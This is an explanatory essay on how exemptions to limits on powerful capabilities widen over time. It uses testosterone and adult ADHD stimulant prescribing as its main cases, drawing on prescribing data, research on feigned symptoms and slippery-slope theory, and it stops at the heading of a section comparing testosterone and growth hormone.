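# How therapeutic and assistive exemptions erode limits on the use of new capabilities

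## What an exemption is and the ways it can widen

US regulators approved testosterone for men who make too little of it because of a disorder of the testicles, pituitary gland or brain. Such disorders are fairly rare, but doctors now prescribe testosterone widely to ageing men whose levels have gradually fallen. Individual doctors widened its use through their prescribing decisions, without a new law to permit it.

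Many rules restrict something powerful but let certain people use it, as rules on testosterone do. A limit on capability deployment is a rule on who may use an ability and for what purpose. The ability may be a drug's effect, a device's function or an AI system's skill. An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that allows uses the limit otherwise forbids, for a named group or purpose. A therapeutic exemption covers the treatment of a medical condition, and an assistive exemption covers uses that help disabled people do what others can already do. Researchers often have separate exemptions.

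Exempt groups tend to grow. An exemption widens when it comes to cover more people, purposes or products, whether in law or only in practice. Some widening is overdue because the original clause missed people who needed it. Widening is erosion when it allows the use that the limit was meant to prevent.

A ban with no exceptions would avoid the problem. But *Distinguishing Therapy and Enhancement* (2002), a staff working paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, pointed out that rejecting new biomedical technologies wholesale would often mean giving up real medical benefits.

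### The parts of an exemption

An exemption has five parts, which the rules on testosterone illustrate. The limit is a 1990 law in which Congress made anabolic steroids, including testosterone, controlled substances, so having them without a prescription is a crime. The exempt group is patients with a medical need. The eligibility test is the criteria and evidence used to decide who falls under the exemption, in this case a doctor's reading of symptoms together with a blood test. The gatekeeper is whoever applies that test, which here is a doctor and elsewhere may be a school team, a sports committee or an app store. The penalty for wrong approval can range, for a doctor, from discipline by a licensing board to prosecution.

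How careful a gatekeeper is depends a good deal on how the penalty for a wrong approval compares with the consequences of a wrong refusal. A doctor who turns away a tired 55-year-old with a borderline result risks a complaint, a lost patient and perhaps a missed diagnosis, but probably risks very little by writing the prescription, unless there is a flagrant pattern of such prescriptions. Approvals can therefore accumulate even if nobody is corrupt.

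Different institutions also set the different parts. A legislature writes the limit, a professional society may write the diagnostic criteria, and a laboratory decides which range its test reports list as normal. Any one of them can change what the exemption covers without consulting the others, and the laboratory may not know it has done so.

### Treatment and enhancement

Therapeutic exemptions rest on a distinction between treating a condition, which restores ordinary functioning, and enhancement, which exceeds it. The best-known attempt to give this distinction a factual basis is *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977), which argues that health is normal functioning, where biology determines the functions and statistics determine what counts as normal.

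His definition starts from a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. Within that class, the normal function of an organ or process is whatever it typically contributes to the individual's survival and reproduction. A person is healthy when every internal part is ready to do its typical jobs at least as efficiently as is typical for the class. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of those abilities below the typical level. The definition sets no upper limit, so a distance runner's unusual heart is healthy. Under this definition, treatment brings a person up to the typical level, and anything that lifts a person already above it is enhancement.

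On Boorse's account, whether a condition is a disease does not depend on whether anyone wants it gone or whether doctors treat it. He pointed out that doctors routinely perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe contraceptives without thinking that a nose or fertility is a disease, and that many recognised diseases have no treatment. He called the rival view, that a disease is whatever falls within medical practice, "medical positivism". The difference matters to legislators because if a rule allows "medical use" and leaves doctors to determine what that means, the exemption is limited only by what doctors are willing to do.

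Whether an ageing man counts as healthy depends heavily on the reference class. By Boorse's definition, a man of 70 whose body works as well as is typical for his age has nothing wrong with him, though he would be deficient in many ways if compared with men of 25. A laboratory that prints one normal range for all adult men has in effect chosen all adult men as the reference class, probably without considering the philosophical question. For Boorse, though, a low hormone level counts as disease only if something works badly as a result, because he wrote that the thyroid's function is to secrete the right amount of hormone for the body's current needs.

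He also conceded that the cut-off on a continuous scale is a convention, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. That seems right for tuberculosis or emphysema, but much less so for attention, mood, height or hormone levels, where no gap separates the ill from the well and a small shift in the threshold can reclassify a very large number of people as ill.

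Other philosophers have criticized the choice of reference class. According to *On the Limits of Kingma’s Critique of Boorse’s Bio-Statistical Theory*, Elselijn Kingma's central objection is that no empirical fact makes age and sex the right classes, so the theory's claim to be value-free fails. Even if only part of this objection is right, whoever chooses the comparison group has a large say in who counts as ill.

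Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health policy, used the idea of normal function for a different purpose, to work out what a health system owes people. He argued, roughly, that disease and disability shrink the range of life plans open to a person, so fairness requires care that restores normal function but does not, in general, require care that goes further. For Daniels, the line between treatment and enhancement limits what a health system must provide. It need not also limit what people may do with their own money, though many exemptions are written as if it did.

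The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003) started from the distinction between therapy and enhancement, then largely gave up on it. The report defined therapy as the use of biotechnical power to restore people with known diseases, disabilities or impairments to a normal state of health, and enhancement as its use to improve the normal workings of body and mind. The Council saw why the distinction appeals to insurers, who pay for therapy but not enhancement. It also saw why the distinction matters for regulation. Doctors have a near-monopoly on giving people these products, so limiting the goals of medicine indirectly limits the technology.

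The Council objected that both terms depend on what counts as normal, which can change. Most human capacities lie along a continuum. If helping a person near the bottom is therapy because that person is at a disadvantage, the average person can claim to be at a disadvantage to the people above. The Council gave the example of growth hormone. If doctors give it to short children until they reach average height, the children who used to be average become the short ones, and they can cite the earlier treatment as a precedent for their own. Under the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes complete mental and social well-being, almost any enhancement that makes a person happier could pass as therapy.

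The distinction is still meaningful despite this objection, since nearly everyone can tell a child with a pituitary tumour from a tall teenager who would like to play basketball. But the objection does show that an eligibility test written in terms of disease will widen whenever the definition of disease widens, and the people who revise those definitions are usually thinking about patients, not about the limit.

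### Five routes and a last step

Of the ways an exemption can widen, broader diagnosis follows most directly from the Council's objection. When a profession broadens its diagnostic criteria, or clinicians apply the existing ones more readily, more people qualify for the exemption even though its text has not changed.

Off-label prescribing can widen an exemption without changing the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for stated uses and controls what its maker may claim about it, but it does not regulate how doctors practise. A doctor may therefore prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has not approved. Much of this is good medicine. Companies run few trials in children or in people with rare cancers, and without off-label use doctors would often have little to offer these patients. But it also means that FDA approval limits marketing much more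 than it limits use.

Paying gatekeepers can widen an exemption even when each of them is honest. If clinics earn a fee for each approval and customers can choose between them, business moves from strict clinics to lenient ones. Eventually most approvals come from lenient clinics, even though no doctor has lowered their standards.

Some exemptions apply to products instead of people. A rule may let pharmacies make their own version of a drug during a shortage, or let a supplier sell a compound for laboratory research. The buyers then include people the rule's drafters did not foresee, and often nobody screens them at the point of sale.

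Competition adds a pressure that the other ways an exemption can widen lack. When an exemption gives people an advantage over others, as it can in sport or a timed exam, each approval gives the remaining competitors a reason to apply.

Diversion, the passing of a legally supplied drug to someone it was not prescribed for, can accompany any of these. It breaches the exemption rather than widening it, though a larger exempt group makes more of the drug available to divert.

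Finally, regulators or legislators may rewrite the rule to match what people already do. They may have learned that the old limit was too tight, or they may have tired of enforcing it. The new text will usually look much the same in either case, so the data they relied on at the time are a better guide to why they changed the rule.

### Why a small exception can change later decisions

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person may find appealing, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Opponents of an exemption often warn that it will lead to something worse, and its supporters reply that anyone can draw a line. Volokh thought this reply missed the point, because a principled line between A and B may well exist, but the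 risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators will choose to draw it there.

He described several mechanisms, and the one that depends on equal treatment fits exemptions best. His example concerns school vouchers, but the same arithmetic applies to exemptions too. Suppose a state bans a drug. One proposal would exempt diagnosed patients, and a more radical one would open access to all adults. Any change needs 55% of the vote. The voters divide as follows.

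| Share of voters | Preference, best to worst | Ban → exemption | Exemption → open access | Ban → open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ban, exemption, open access | no | no | no |
| 20% | ban, open access, exemption | no | yes | no |
| 20% | exemption, ban, open access | yes | no | no |
| 10% | exemption, open access, ban | yes | no | yes |
| 10% | open access, ban, exemption | no | yes | yes |
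| 30% | open access, exemption, ban | yes | yes | yes |
| Votes in favour | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If supporters of open access propose it outright, it gets only 50% of the vote and fails. If the exemption passes first, open access then passes too, although nobody has changed their mind. The 20% who prefer a ban now vote for open access, because they think it is even worse to give a drug to a person with a diagnosis and refuse it to a neighbour who is just as badly off but has no diagnosis. The voters who wanted only the exemption end up with the outcome they liked least, and they cannot restore the ban, because that would also get only 50%.

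Exemptions can also widen because detailed eligibility tests take effort to apply and officials dislike second-guessing other people's judgement. Volokh gave the example of a special rule for especially serious crimes, which courts may stretch to more and more offences because they hesitate to tell a legislature that a crime is not serious. A medical board reviewing another doctor's diagnosis is in much the same position.

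An exemption can also widen by changing public opinion. People with little time to study a question treat the law as evidence about it, and Volokh thought this was often reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, for example, may infer from its illegality that it is dangerous. By the same reasoning, they may infer that a drug doctors lawfully give to thousands of patients is fairly safe. Volokh conjectured that the effect is strongest where people hold no firm view, trust the institution and regard the question as one for experts. Medicine seems to meet all three conditions.

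Exemptions also create interest groups. In another of Volokh's examples, Congress legalises marijuana sales but bans advertising, and the new industry then lobbies to lift the ban. Patients, clinics and manufacturers can all gain a stake in an exemption once it passes.

Scholars of technology call something similar "function creep", the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and none had analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The word "imperceptibly" is important because innovation also gives systems new functions. In function creep, Koops argues, people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as a change in kind, so the discussion it calls for does not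 take place.

Koops was writing about data systems, but the idea applies fairly well here. Each additional man on testosterone looks like one more ordinary patient. After enough of them, the drug has largely become a treatment for ageing, and it is hard to identify when anyone decided that it should.

Still, philosophers often dismiss slippery-slope arguments as empirically ill-founded and logically fallacious (Fumagalli 2020, *Slipping on slippery slope arguments*), and many of the arguments deserve it. Volokh himself showed how easily a first step can fail to lead to a second. If 30% of voters want no change, 40% want a modest one and 30% want a sweeping one, and the voters at both ends prefer the modest change to the opposite extreme, then the moderates win both votes, and the exemption passes but doesn't widen. An argument that names no mechanism for widening gives no reason to expect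 a different result.

Some of the mechanisms can tighten a rule. Volokh described voters who think a ban is slightly unwise but consider open contempt for the law worse, so they support harsher enforcement once people start to flout the ban. Widespread abuse of an exemption could therefore lead to a crackdown as easily as to giving up the limit.

The order of events is also weak evidence that one rule led to another. Volokh closed with the example of a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 its vice-chairwoman said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places; the commission was concerned with minors buying from cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But medical evidence and public attitudes to smoking were changing throughout those years, and the ban might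 have come without the earlier rule.

We can do better by looking at the reasons people gave for the first step. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article on the same subject, stresses that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification. "These patients lack a hormone that their bodies should make" justifies only a fairly limited exemption, while "These patients feel better on it" could cover almost anyone.

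If enough people oppose a good exemption because they fear what might follow, it fails, and the patients it would have helped don't benefit. Volokh called this the slippery slope inefficiency. His main remedy was a firm barrier to the later step they fear, such as a constitutional right, so that people can safely agree to the modest exemption.

### Telling erosion from unmet need

A rising number of exempt people does not by itself prove erosion. If doctors used to miss most cases of a condition, better diagnosis would raise the number as steeply as abuse would. Telling the two apart requires knowing who the new users are, whether they meet the criteria, and whether they benefit.

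Prescribing records or surveys can show who the new users are, which is often the easiest thing to find out. Growth among groups that doctors had long overlooked suggests unmet need. If the new users are mostly people with money and a competitive motive, that suggests they are seeking an advantage, although it may only mean that they can afford the assessment.

The criteria may have changed since the exemption began, so new users who meet today's definition might not have met the original one. It then matters whether the revision was based on new evidence about who benefits or was made to match what gatekeepers were already approving.

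Benefit is the hardest to measure and probably matters most. Erosion is clearest when people who don't meet the criteria take the drug and gain nothing from it. If they do benefit, with little harm to anyone else, the criteria may be too narrow. When people meet every criterion and still don't benefit, that suggests a bad eligibility test rather than dishonest applicants. Benefit to the user also doesn't always justify use. A runner who wins because of a banned drug has benefited, but the ban exists to protect other runners from that unfair advantage.

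Good evidence on all three questions is rare. Where it is missing, the honest verdict on a growing exemption is that nobody yet knows.

Medical cases bear on AI rules because those rules now contain similar exceptions for medical, accessibility and research uses, with gatekeepers to apply them. The AI exceptions are recent, while some of the medical ones have decades of prescribing data and enforcement to study. Both kinds of technology can also spread to new uses. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that people can use a technique for purposes its makers never imagined, and that even work on linking brains to machines began as an effort to help blind and deaf people. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, goes further and describes function creep as the normal way in which algorithmic systems operate. Software differs from a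 pill, most obviously because it is easier to copy, so the medical record can suggest where an AI exemption is likely to widen but can't settle whether it will.

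## Wider diagnosis: stimulants and adult ADHD

Amphetamine and methylphenidate, best known as Adderall and Ritalin, help people concentrate and stay awake. US law puts both in Schedule II, the strictest category for drugs with an accepted medical use, and makes it a crime to have them without a prescription. The main exempt group is people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a lasting pattern of inattention, hyperactivity or impulsiveness that begins in childhood and interferes with everyday life. Most of that group used to be children, but adults now receive most of the prescriptions. This shift happened without Congress having to change the limit.

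### A diagnosis without a laboratory test

No blood test, brain scan or genetic test can diagnose ADHD. A clinician asks how often the patient loses things, interrupts people or leaves tasks unfinished, and decides whether the answers indicate a disorder. Almost everyone does these things sometimes, so the diagnosis depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do. The patient supplies most of the evidence on both.

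Clinicians can't diagnose ADHD from tests of attention and memory alone, and don't need those tests to diagnose it, because no single cognitive profile goes with the disorder (Becke, Tucha and colleagues, 2023, *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery*). Trying a stimulant can't confirm the diagnosis either, because stimulants make most people more alert whether or not they have ADHD.

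A careful assessment relies on corroboration instead. At the German specialist clinic that supplied most of Becke's patients, two experienced clinicians interviewed each person at length. Where they could, they also asked parents, partners or employers about problems at school, home or work, and looked for evidence such as bad teacher reports, lost jobs and poor driving records. They required an account of childhood symptoms before making a diagnosis. Of the 79 people the researchers considered for their ADHD group, 16 were left out because nobody could confirm the diagnosis.

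Most adults don't get an assessment like that. In the Axios article *ADHD medication surges for young women*, Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, said that ADHD is hard for non-specialists to diagnose, particularly in people who weren't assessed as children. He added that the US still lacks well-established national guidelines for treating it in adults.

### How the criteria came to cover adults

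US clinicians take their diagnostic criteria from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The 1968 edition listed a "hyperkinetic reaction of childhood" and said it usually faded in adolescence. The 1980 edition renamed it attention deficit disorder and added a residual type for people who had outgrown the hyperactivity but still had other symptoms. By 1994 the manual required at least six symptoms from a list of nine, and some had to have caused impairment before age seven.

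The 2013 edition made adult diagnosis easier. It lowered the threshold to five symptoms for anyone aged 17 or over, raised the latest age of onset from seven to twelve, and dropped the requirement that childhood symptoms had caused impairment. It also added adult examples, such as trouble with paperwork and long documents. Psychiatrists made these changes because studies that followed hyperactive children into adulthood found that many kept having problems even as their symptom count fell. But the changes also allowed the diagnosis of people who had never met the older criteria.

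The requirement that symptoms began in childhood limits the number of adults who qualify for an ADHD diagnosis more than any other criterion. *The misuse of prescription stimulants* (Todorić Laidlaw, Caratan and Štracak, 2025) estimates that 2.58% of adults worldwide, or about 140 million people, meet the definition with this requirement. Without it, the estimate rises to 6.76%, or about 366 million. A clinician who skips the questions about childhood, or who accepts a 35-year-old's vague memory of being a daydreamer, is in effect applying the broader definition. *Misuse and diversion of stimulant medications prescribed for the treatment of ADHD* (Forrest, Chen and Jagadheesan, 2025) quotes 6.76% as the prevalence of ADHD in adults without mentioning that this figure omits the childhood requirement.

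### The prescribing record

The best US figures come from IQVIA, a health-data company that counts prescriptions on behalf of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Its database holds about 94% of retail prescriptions, and it estimates the rest. According to IQVIA's *Stimulant Prescription Trends in the United States from 2012* (2024), pharmacies dispensed 50.4 million stimulant prescriptions in 2012 and 80.8 million in 2023, while the number of patients rose from 11.1 million to 16.5 million. *The Rise in Stimulant Prescribing* (Laughery, 2026), a DEA slide presentation, puts these increases at 60.1% and 48.2%. The US population grew by about 7% over the same years, so the share of Americans who filled a stimulant prescription rose from roughly 3.5% to 4.9%.

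Nearly half of the increase in patients came in 2023, when IQVIA's count jumped by 18% although new prescriptions rose by less than 2%. New diagnoses can't explain that jump, so the rise of about 26% from 2012 to 2022 is probably a safer guide. Prescriptions grew by 58% over that decade, so roughly half of the growth came from patients filling more prescriptions each year.

All of the growth came from people over 20. Between 2012 and 2023, prescriptions fell by 19% among children aged ten or under and stayed at about 17.7 million among people aged 11 to 20, but rose from 5.4 million to 18.4 million among people aged 31 to 40. People aged 20 or under filled more than half of all stimulant prescriptions in 2012 and less than a third in 2023. Prescriptions rose by 92% for women and girls and by 36% for men and boys, and since 2022 female patients have filled more prescriptions than male patients.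 Axios reports a similar pattern in more recent data from the analytics firm Trilliant Health. Between 2018 and 2024, stimulant prescriptions rose by 94% among commercially insured women aged 18 to 44 and by 65% among men of the same age.

The available data don't clearly show how many of the new patients had an ADHD diagnosis. IQVIA matched new prescriptions from 2019 to 2023 with medical claims and found an ADHD diagnosis in the previous year for only 39% of them, but it may have missed some diagnoses because the claims data leave out visits that patients paid for in cash. A Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study of insured people from 2016 to 2021 found a diagnosis on record for most of those with stimulant prescriptions, PsychiatryOnline reported. The CDC study included people who had taken the drugs for years, whereas IQVIA looked only at those starting them.

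Canadian records show more precisely when the number of adults starting treatment began to rise. In *Patterns of prescription stimulant initiation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Gomes, Tadrous and colleagues (2026) used Ontario's health records to identify 327,053 adults who started a stimulant between January 2016 and June 2024. They used an interrupted time-series analysis, which fits separate lines to the monthly rates before and after a given date and tests whether the level or slope changed. The rate of new prescriptions was stable until the pandemic began, dropped immediately, and then climbed steeply. Over the whole period it nearly tripled, from 0.16 to 0.44 new recipients a month per 1,000 adults.

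This design can show when a change happened but not why, because video appointments, looser rules on prescribing without an in-person visit, more distress and more talk of ADHD on social media all arrived at about the same time. Details of who prescribed, and to whom, help a little. The share of new recipients started by psychiatrists fell from 25.5% before the pandemic to 18.0% during it, while the share started by nurses and nurse practitioners rose from 1.7% to 9.6%, according to CIDRAP's news report on the study, *Stimulant prescribing for adults doubled over COVID pandemic, analysis suggests*. The median time between a patient's first visit for ADHD and the first prescription fell from 2,493 days to 348. Clinicians may have become hastier. But the earlier gap of nearly seven years probably came from people who were diagnosed when young and returned to treatment later, so the drop may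 mostly mean that the newer patients were newly diagnosed.

The Ontario figures also suggest that diagnosis contributed more to the growth than off-label use did. CIDRAP reports that the number of new recipients whose records indicated ADHD or a childhood behavioural disorder roughly tripled between February 2020 and June 2024, while the number with records indicating anxiety or depression grew by 74%. But only 28.7% of new recipients had a previous visit for ADHD on file, so the reason for most of these prescriptions is uncertain.

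American data on other drugs support the same conclusion. HMP Global Learning Network's *ADHD medication use sharply increased during COVID-19 pandemic* describes a study of new US prescriptions from April 2018 to March 2022. New stimulant prescriptions for people aged 20 to 39 rose by 30% during the pandemic, and new prescriptions for non-stimulant ADHD drugs rose by 81%, while the trends for antidepressants and benzodiazepines did not change significantly. If general distress or easier access to doctors explained the growth on their own, antidepressant prescriptions should have risen too. In IQVIA's longer series, non-stimulants grew by 50% between 2012 and 2021, compared with 45% for stimulants. Few people want non-stimulants for an all-night study session, so people pretending to have ADHD to get Adderall would not produce that pattern, but a wider diagnosis would.

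### How many applicants feign

Some people do feign ADHD. Fuermaier, Tucha and colleagues (2021), in *Feigning ADHD and stimulant misuse among Dutch university students*, cite three North American studies in which 15 to 48% of college students who came for an ADHD assessment showed signs of exaggerated or feigned symptoms. These figures cover only students who sought an assessment, not all students.

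Researchers usually get such figures from validity tests, which look difficult but are easy even for people with real impairments. The Test of Memory Malingering, for example, shows 50 pictures and then asks the person to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who gets fewer than 45 right is probably not trying, or is trying to look impaired. Becke and colleagues cite a study in which that cut-off flagged 56% of non-genuine performances and 7% of genuine ones.

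At those error rates, if 15 of every 100 applicants feign, the test catches about eight of them and also flags about six of the 85 honest applicants. Roughly two in five of those who fail are therefore honest. People can also fail because they are tired or anxious, or because they exaggerate a real disorder for fear that the clinician won't believe them.

The 15 to 48% range comes largely from early studies that counted a single failed test as non-credible performance. Later studies required at least two failures and found rates of 11 to 19%, according to Becke and colleagues. In *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, 16% of 392 adults under assessment for ADHD failed two or more tests, as did 9.4% of 1,045 students who had a broader educational assessment. The paper also cites research in which between a third and a half of adults with ADHD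 failed a single memory-based validity test. An estimate between 10 and 20% therefore seems better than one near 48%, although it misses people who feign well.

Faking ADHD well is not very hard. Becke and colleagues asked 151 students to fake it on a full set of cognitive tests, some with no help and others after reading the diagnostic criteria or a description of the assessment. The researchers set each cut-off so that it wrongly flagged at most 10% of their genuine patients. The best single measure caught 65% of the fakers, and the worst caught none. A rule that combined results across the whole set caught about 58%. These figures may overstate how well the tests work, because the researchers had already removed four patients from the ADHD group for failing a memory test.

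Surveys of intentions give much lower numbers. Fuermaier and colleagues surveyed 1,071 Dutch students without an ADHD diagnosis, and 2.2% said they had considered feigning it. Another 16.8% said they knew someone who did, but many may have been thinking of the same few people. Among students who saw some benefit in feigning, 41% mentioned the medication and 50% mentioned academic help such as extra exam time.

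### What an imperfect assessment lets through

Some simple algebra shows how the number of people who feign affects the group that gains approval. Suppose a share *b* of applicants feign ADHD, the assessment catches a share *s* of them, and clinicians approve honest applicants at a rate *p*. Then *b*(1 − *s*) of all applicants are feigners who get through, and (1 − *b*)*p* are honest people who do. The feigned share of approvals is

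*b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

Suppose an assessment catches half of the feigners and approves 90% of honest applicants. If 25 of 100 applicants feign, clinicians approve 12.5 feigners and 67.5 honest people, so about 16% of approvals go to feigners. If 50 feign, clinicians approve 25 feigners and 45 honest people, and the feigners' share rises to about 36%, even though the clinicians are just as careful. The table gives the share for other values, with *p* still at 0.9.

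| Share of applicants who feign | Assessment catches none | Catches half | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 25% | 27% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 53% | 36% | 18% |

A clinic that attracts many people feigning ADHD needs a far better assessment than one that attracts few, if it is to end up with the same mix of patients. If half of its applicants are feigning, the assessment must catch five in six of them to bring their share of patients back down to 16%.

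A stricter assessment may not reduce the share of approvals that go to people who feign. Suppose the clinic where a quarter of applicants feign adopts an assessment that detects 60% of them instead of half, but approves only 70% of honest applicants. Feigners still make up about 16% of approvals, and the number of honest people turned away triples, from 7.5 to 22.5 in every 100 applicants. A new assessment lowers the feigned share only if it is better at telling feigning applicants from honest ones.

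The formula's weakest point is its assumption that every honest applicant is eligible. Poor sleep, anxiety, depression and heavy drinking can all cause inattention, which a person may sincerely mistake for ADHD. If one in five of the honest people whom clinicians approve doesn't meet the criteria, the share of approvals outside the exemption rises from 16% to about a third in the same example. Slightly more than half of the people wrongly approved would then be sincere, so no test for lying would identify them.

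### Misuse by people with prescriptions

People prescribed stimulants don't always use them as prescribed. Forrest and colleagues pooled six surveys of people with current or past stimulant prescriptions and estimated that 22.6% had misused the medication in the past year (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 32.1%). They also estimated that 18.2% had sold or given some away in a year.

All six surveys relied on self-reports, and their results varied so much that the average means little. The pooled analysis defined misuse as taking more than the prescribed dose, snorting or injecting the drug, combining it with alcohol or other drugs, or using it for anything but ADHD. The surveys used their own definitions, and some also counted taking other people's pills. Five of the six sampled university students, and in one of those only 20 respondents answered the questions about misuse. The sixth covered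 US adults aged 18 to 49, including 827 with current or past prescriptions. Its misuse rate was 11.7%, about half the pooled figure.

*Examining the Myth of Prescribed Stimulant Misuse among Individuals with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* reports that half of the studies of adults in treatment found no misuse, and the others found rates between 8.6 and 29%. Physician's Weekly reports that in a survey of 83,762 adults, 25.3% of those who used prescription stimulants reported misusing them.

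Misuse in this sense is also poor evidence that someone didn't qualify for the drug. A patient with severe ADHD who takes an extra pill before a deadline counts as a misuser, while someone who faked the disorder and takes the pills as directed does not. Forrest and colleagues note that people with ADHD who misuse their medication may do so more often to stay alert or perform better at work or college than to get high.

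### The case for unmet need

Clinicians long thought of ADHD as a disorder of disruptive boys. Inattentive girls caused less trouble and were less likely to see a specialist, and some of them are now in their thirties and forties. In Unity Health Toronto's *Doubling of new prescriptions for ADHD medications among adults*, Tadrous, the Ontario study's senior author, says that greater awareness and better access to care have probably contributed to the increase, after a history of under-diagnosis in adults, particularly women. He also warns that social media and online assessment may be causing misdiagnoses.

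According to the survey analysis in Physician's Weekly, women aged 35 to 64 had the largest increase in people receiving stimulants, from 1.2 million in early 2019 to 1.7 million in late 2022, but misused the drugs less than other groups did. If the growth came mainly from women seeking an edge, misuse should be common among them. Their lower rate of misuse is some of the best evidence available that part of the wider diagnosis meets real need.

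*Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (Staley, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) uses a CDC national survey to profile all adults with a diagnosis. In late 2023 about 6.0% of US adults, or 15.5 million people, said they currently had ADHD. They were more likely than adults without a diagnosis to live below the poverty line (22% against 12%) and less likely to have a degree. That doesn't look like a group of ambitious professionals buying an advantage, although people under 25, who often have low incomes and unfinished degrees, made up a larger share of it than of other adults. More than a third of those with ADHD had received no treatment in the past year, and only a third had taken a stimulant. The profile is rough because the survey included only 444 people with ADHD, relied on their own reports of the diagnosis, and drew on panels with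 response rates of about 4%.

Leaving real ADHD untreated does harm. Randomised trials have shown that stimulants reduce adults' symptoms over weeks. Staley and colleagues cite research linking drug treatment to fewer accidental injuries, less substance use disorder and fewer deaths from unnatural causes. Forrest and colleagues add evidence of better driving and fewer suicide attempts among young people. Much of the long-term evidence is observational, so some of the difference may arise because healthier or better-organised patients are more likely to take their medication, but dismissing all of this evidence would be odd.

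Whether 6.0% is too many depends largely on the criterion that ADHD must begin in childhood. The figure is more than twice the worldwide estimate for adult ADHD that began in childhood, but slightly below the estimate that ignores age of onset. People can therefore cite it as evidence of either over-diagnosis or missed cases. Staley and colleagues found that 55.9% of adults with ADHD were diagnosed at 18 or later. These adults may still have had symptoms in childhood, but clinicians have to check for this, and no national data show how often they do.

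Olfson told Axios that many people who need stimulants probably aren't getting them, and that others are taking them without needing them. The evidence fits that mixed account better than either explanation alone. Growth among middle-aged women looks more like overdue treatment. The case for erosion is stronger among students, who have more to gain from a study drug and tend to show more misuse in surveys. The data aren't sufficient to estimate how much of the growth is overdue treatment and how much is erosion.

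### Quotas and the shortage after 2022

The US also limits stimulants independently of diagnosis. Each year the DEA sets an aggregate production quota, a limit on how much of each Schedule II substance companies may make. Under its order for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the amounts should cover estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, exports and reserve stocks. The agency then divides the total among manufacturers, and a company that uses up its share has to apply for more. A quota can restrain a growing exemption, but it limits supply without regard to which patients are eligible.

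In October 2022 the country ran short of immediate-release mixed amphetamine salts, the drug in ordinary Adderall (HealthDay, *Stimulant Dispensing to Children Decreased After Start of Pandemic, During Shortage*, 2025). A year later, Staley and colleagues found that 71.5% of adults with ADHD who took stimulants had had trouble filling a prescription in the past year because the pharmacy didn't have the drug. That estimate is based on 152 people, has a confidence interval of 61 to 81%, and includes people who eventually got their medication.

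Misuse fell sharply at the same time. *Misuse of ADHD prescription stimulants in adults* (Maglione, Batra and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the US evidence for the government. Its evidence summary, excerpted by the patient organisation CHADD in *Rapid Evidence Product*, draws on two national surveys. In Monitoring the Future, past-year misuse of Adderall-type drugs among people aged 19 to 30 fell from 7.8% in 2022 to 3.7% in 2023. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, misuse of any prescription stimulant among people aged 18 to 25 fell from 7.5% in 2016 to 3.1% in 2023. The second comparison starts six years before the shortage, so some of that decline may have happened before the shortage began.

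Scarcity probably did contribute to the drop in misuse. Misuse of Ritalin, which was easier to find, stayed at 1.2%, according to epocrates' *ADHD stimulant misuse drops sharply, but some heavy users remain* (2026), a summary of the journal article. Most people who misuse stimulants get them from friends or relatives with a prescription (Abrams, *ADHD medication misuse declines among U.S. adults, study finds*, 2026). Forrest and colleagues describe a survey in which students who gave away or sold their pills took them on fewer days a week than other patients and so had some to spare. Patients who aren't sure of next month's refill have a good reason to keep their spare pills.

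But supply changed much less than misuse did. According to IQVIA, Adderall-type prescriptions fell by only about 7% in 2023, while prescriptions for all stimulants rose by 1.4% as patients switched to other drugs. A 7% drop could halve misuse only if nearly all of the missing pills were ones that patients would otherwise have shared. That is possible, but changes in attitudes or survey error may also have contributed.

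Quotas were also only one cause of the scarcity. The epocrates summary lists manufacturing problems and surging demand alongside tighter quotas. In August 2023 the FDA and the DEA said in a joint letter that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their 2022 amphetamine quota. This suggests that the national ceiling wasn't the main obstacle that year, although individual companies may still have hit their own limits. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reports that the DEA raised the 2025 quota for d-amphetamine from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams but denied that medical demand exceeded the old quota, saying the increase was for developing new products. The DEA adjusted its 2026 quotas for amphetamine and methylphenidate again in November 2026.

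The trend after 2023 is less clear. Maglione told Abrams that the lower misuse rates had held, but Patrick, Miech and colleagues (2026) found in the *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report* that non-medical use of any prescription drug among people aged 19 to 30 rose from 8.3% in 2024 to 10.5% in 2025. That measure includes sedatives and opioids, so the increase doesn't show that stimulant misuse has risen again.

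The shortage did not reverse the trend toward wider diagnosis either. In 2023, prescriptions for people aged 31 to 50, the group behind most of the growth, rose another 5.5%, while those for people aged 11 to 30 fell 3%. Patients with long-standing diagnoses competed with everyone else for whatever pharmacies had in stock. In 2024, the CDC warned that people who couldn't fill their prescriptions might turn to illegal sellers, whose counterfeit pills can contain fentanyl.

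## Off-label prescribing: testosterone and growth hormone compared

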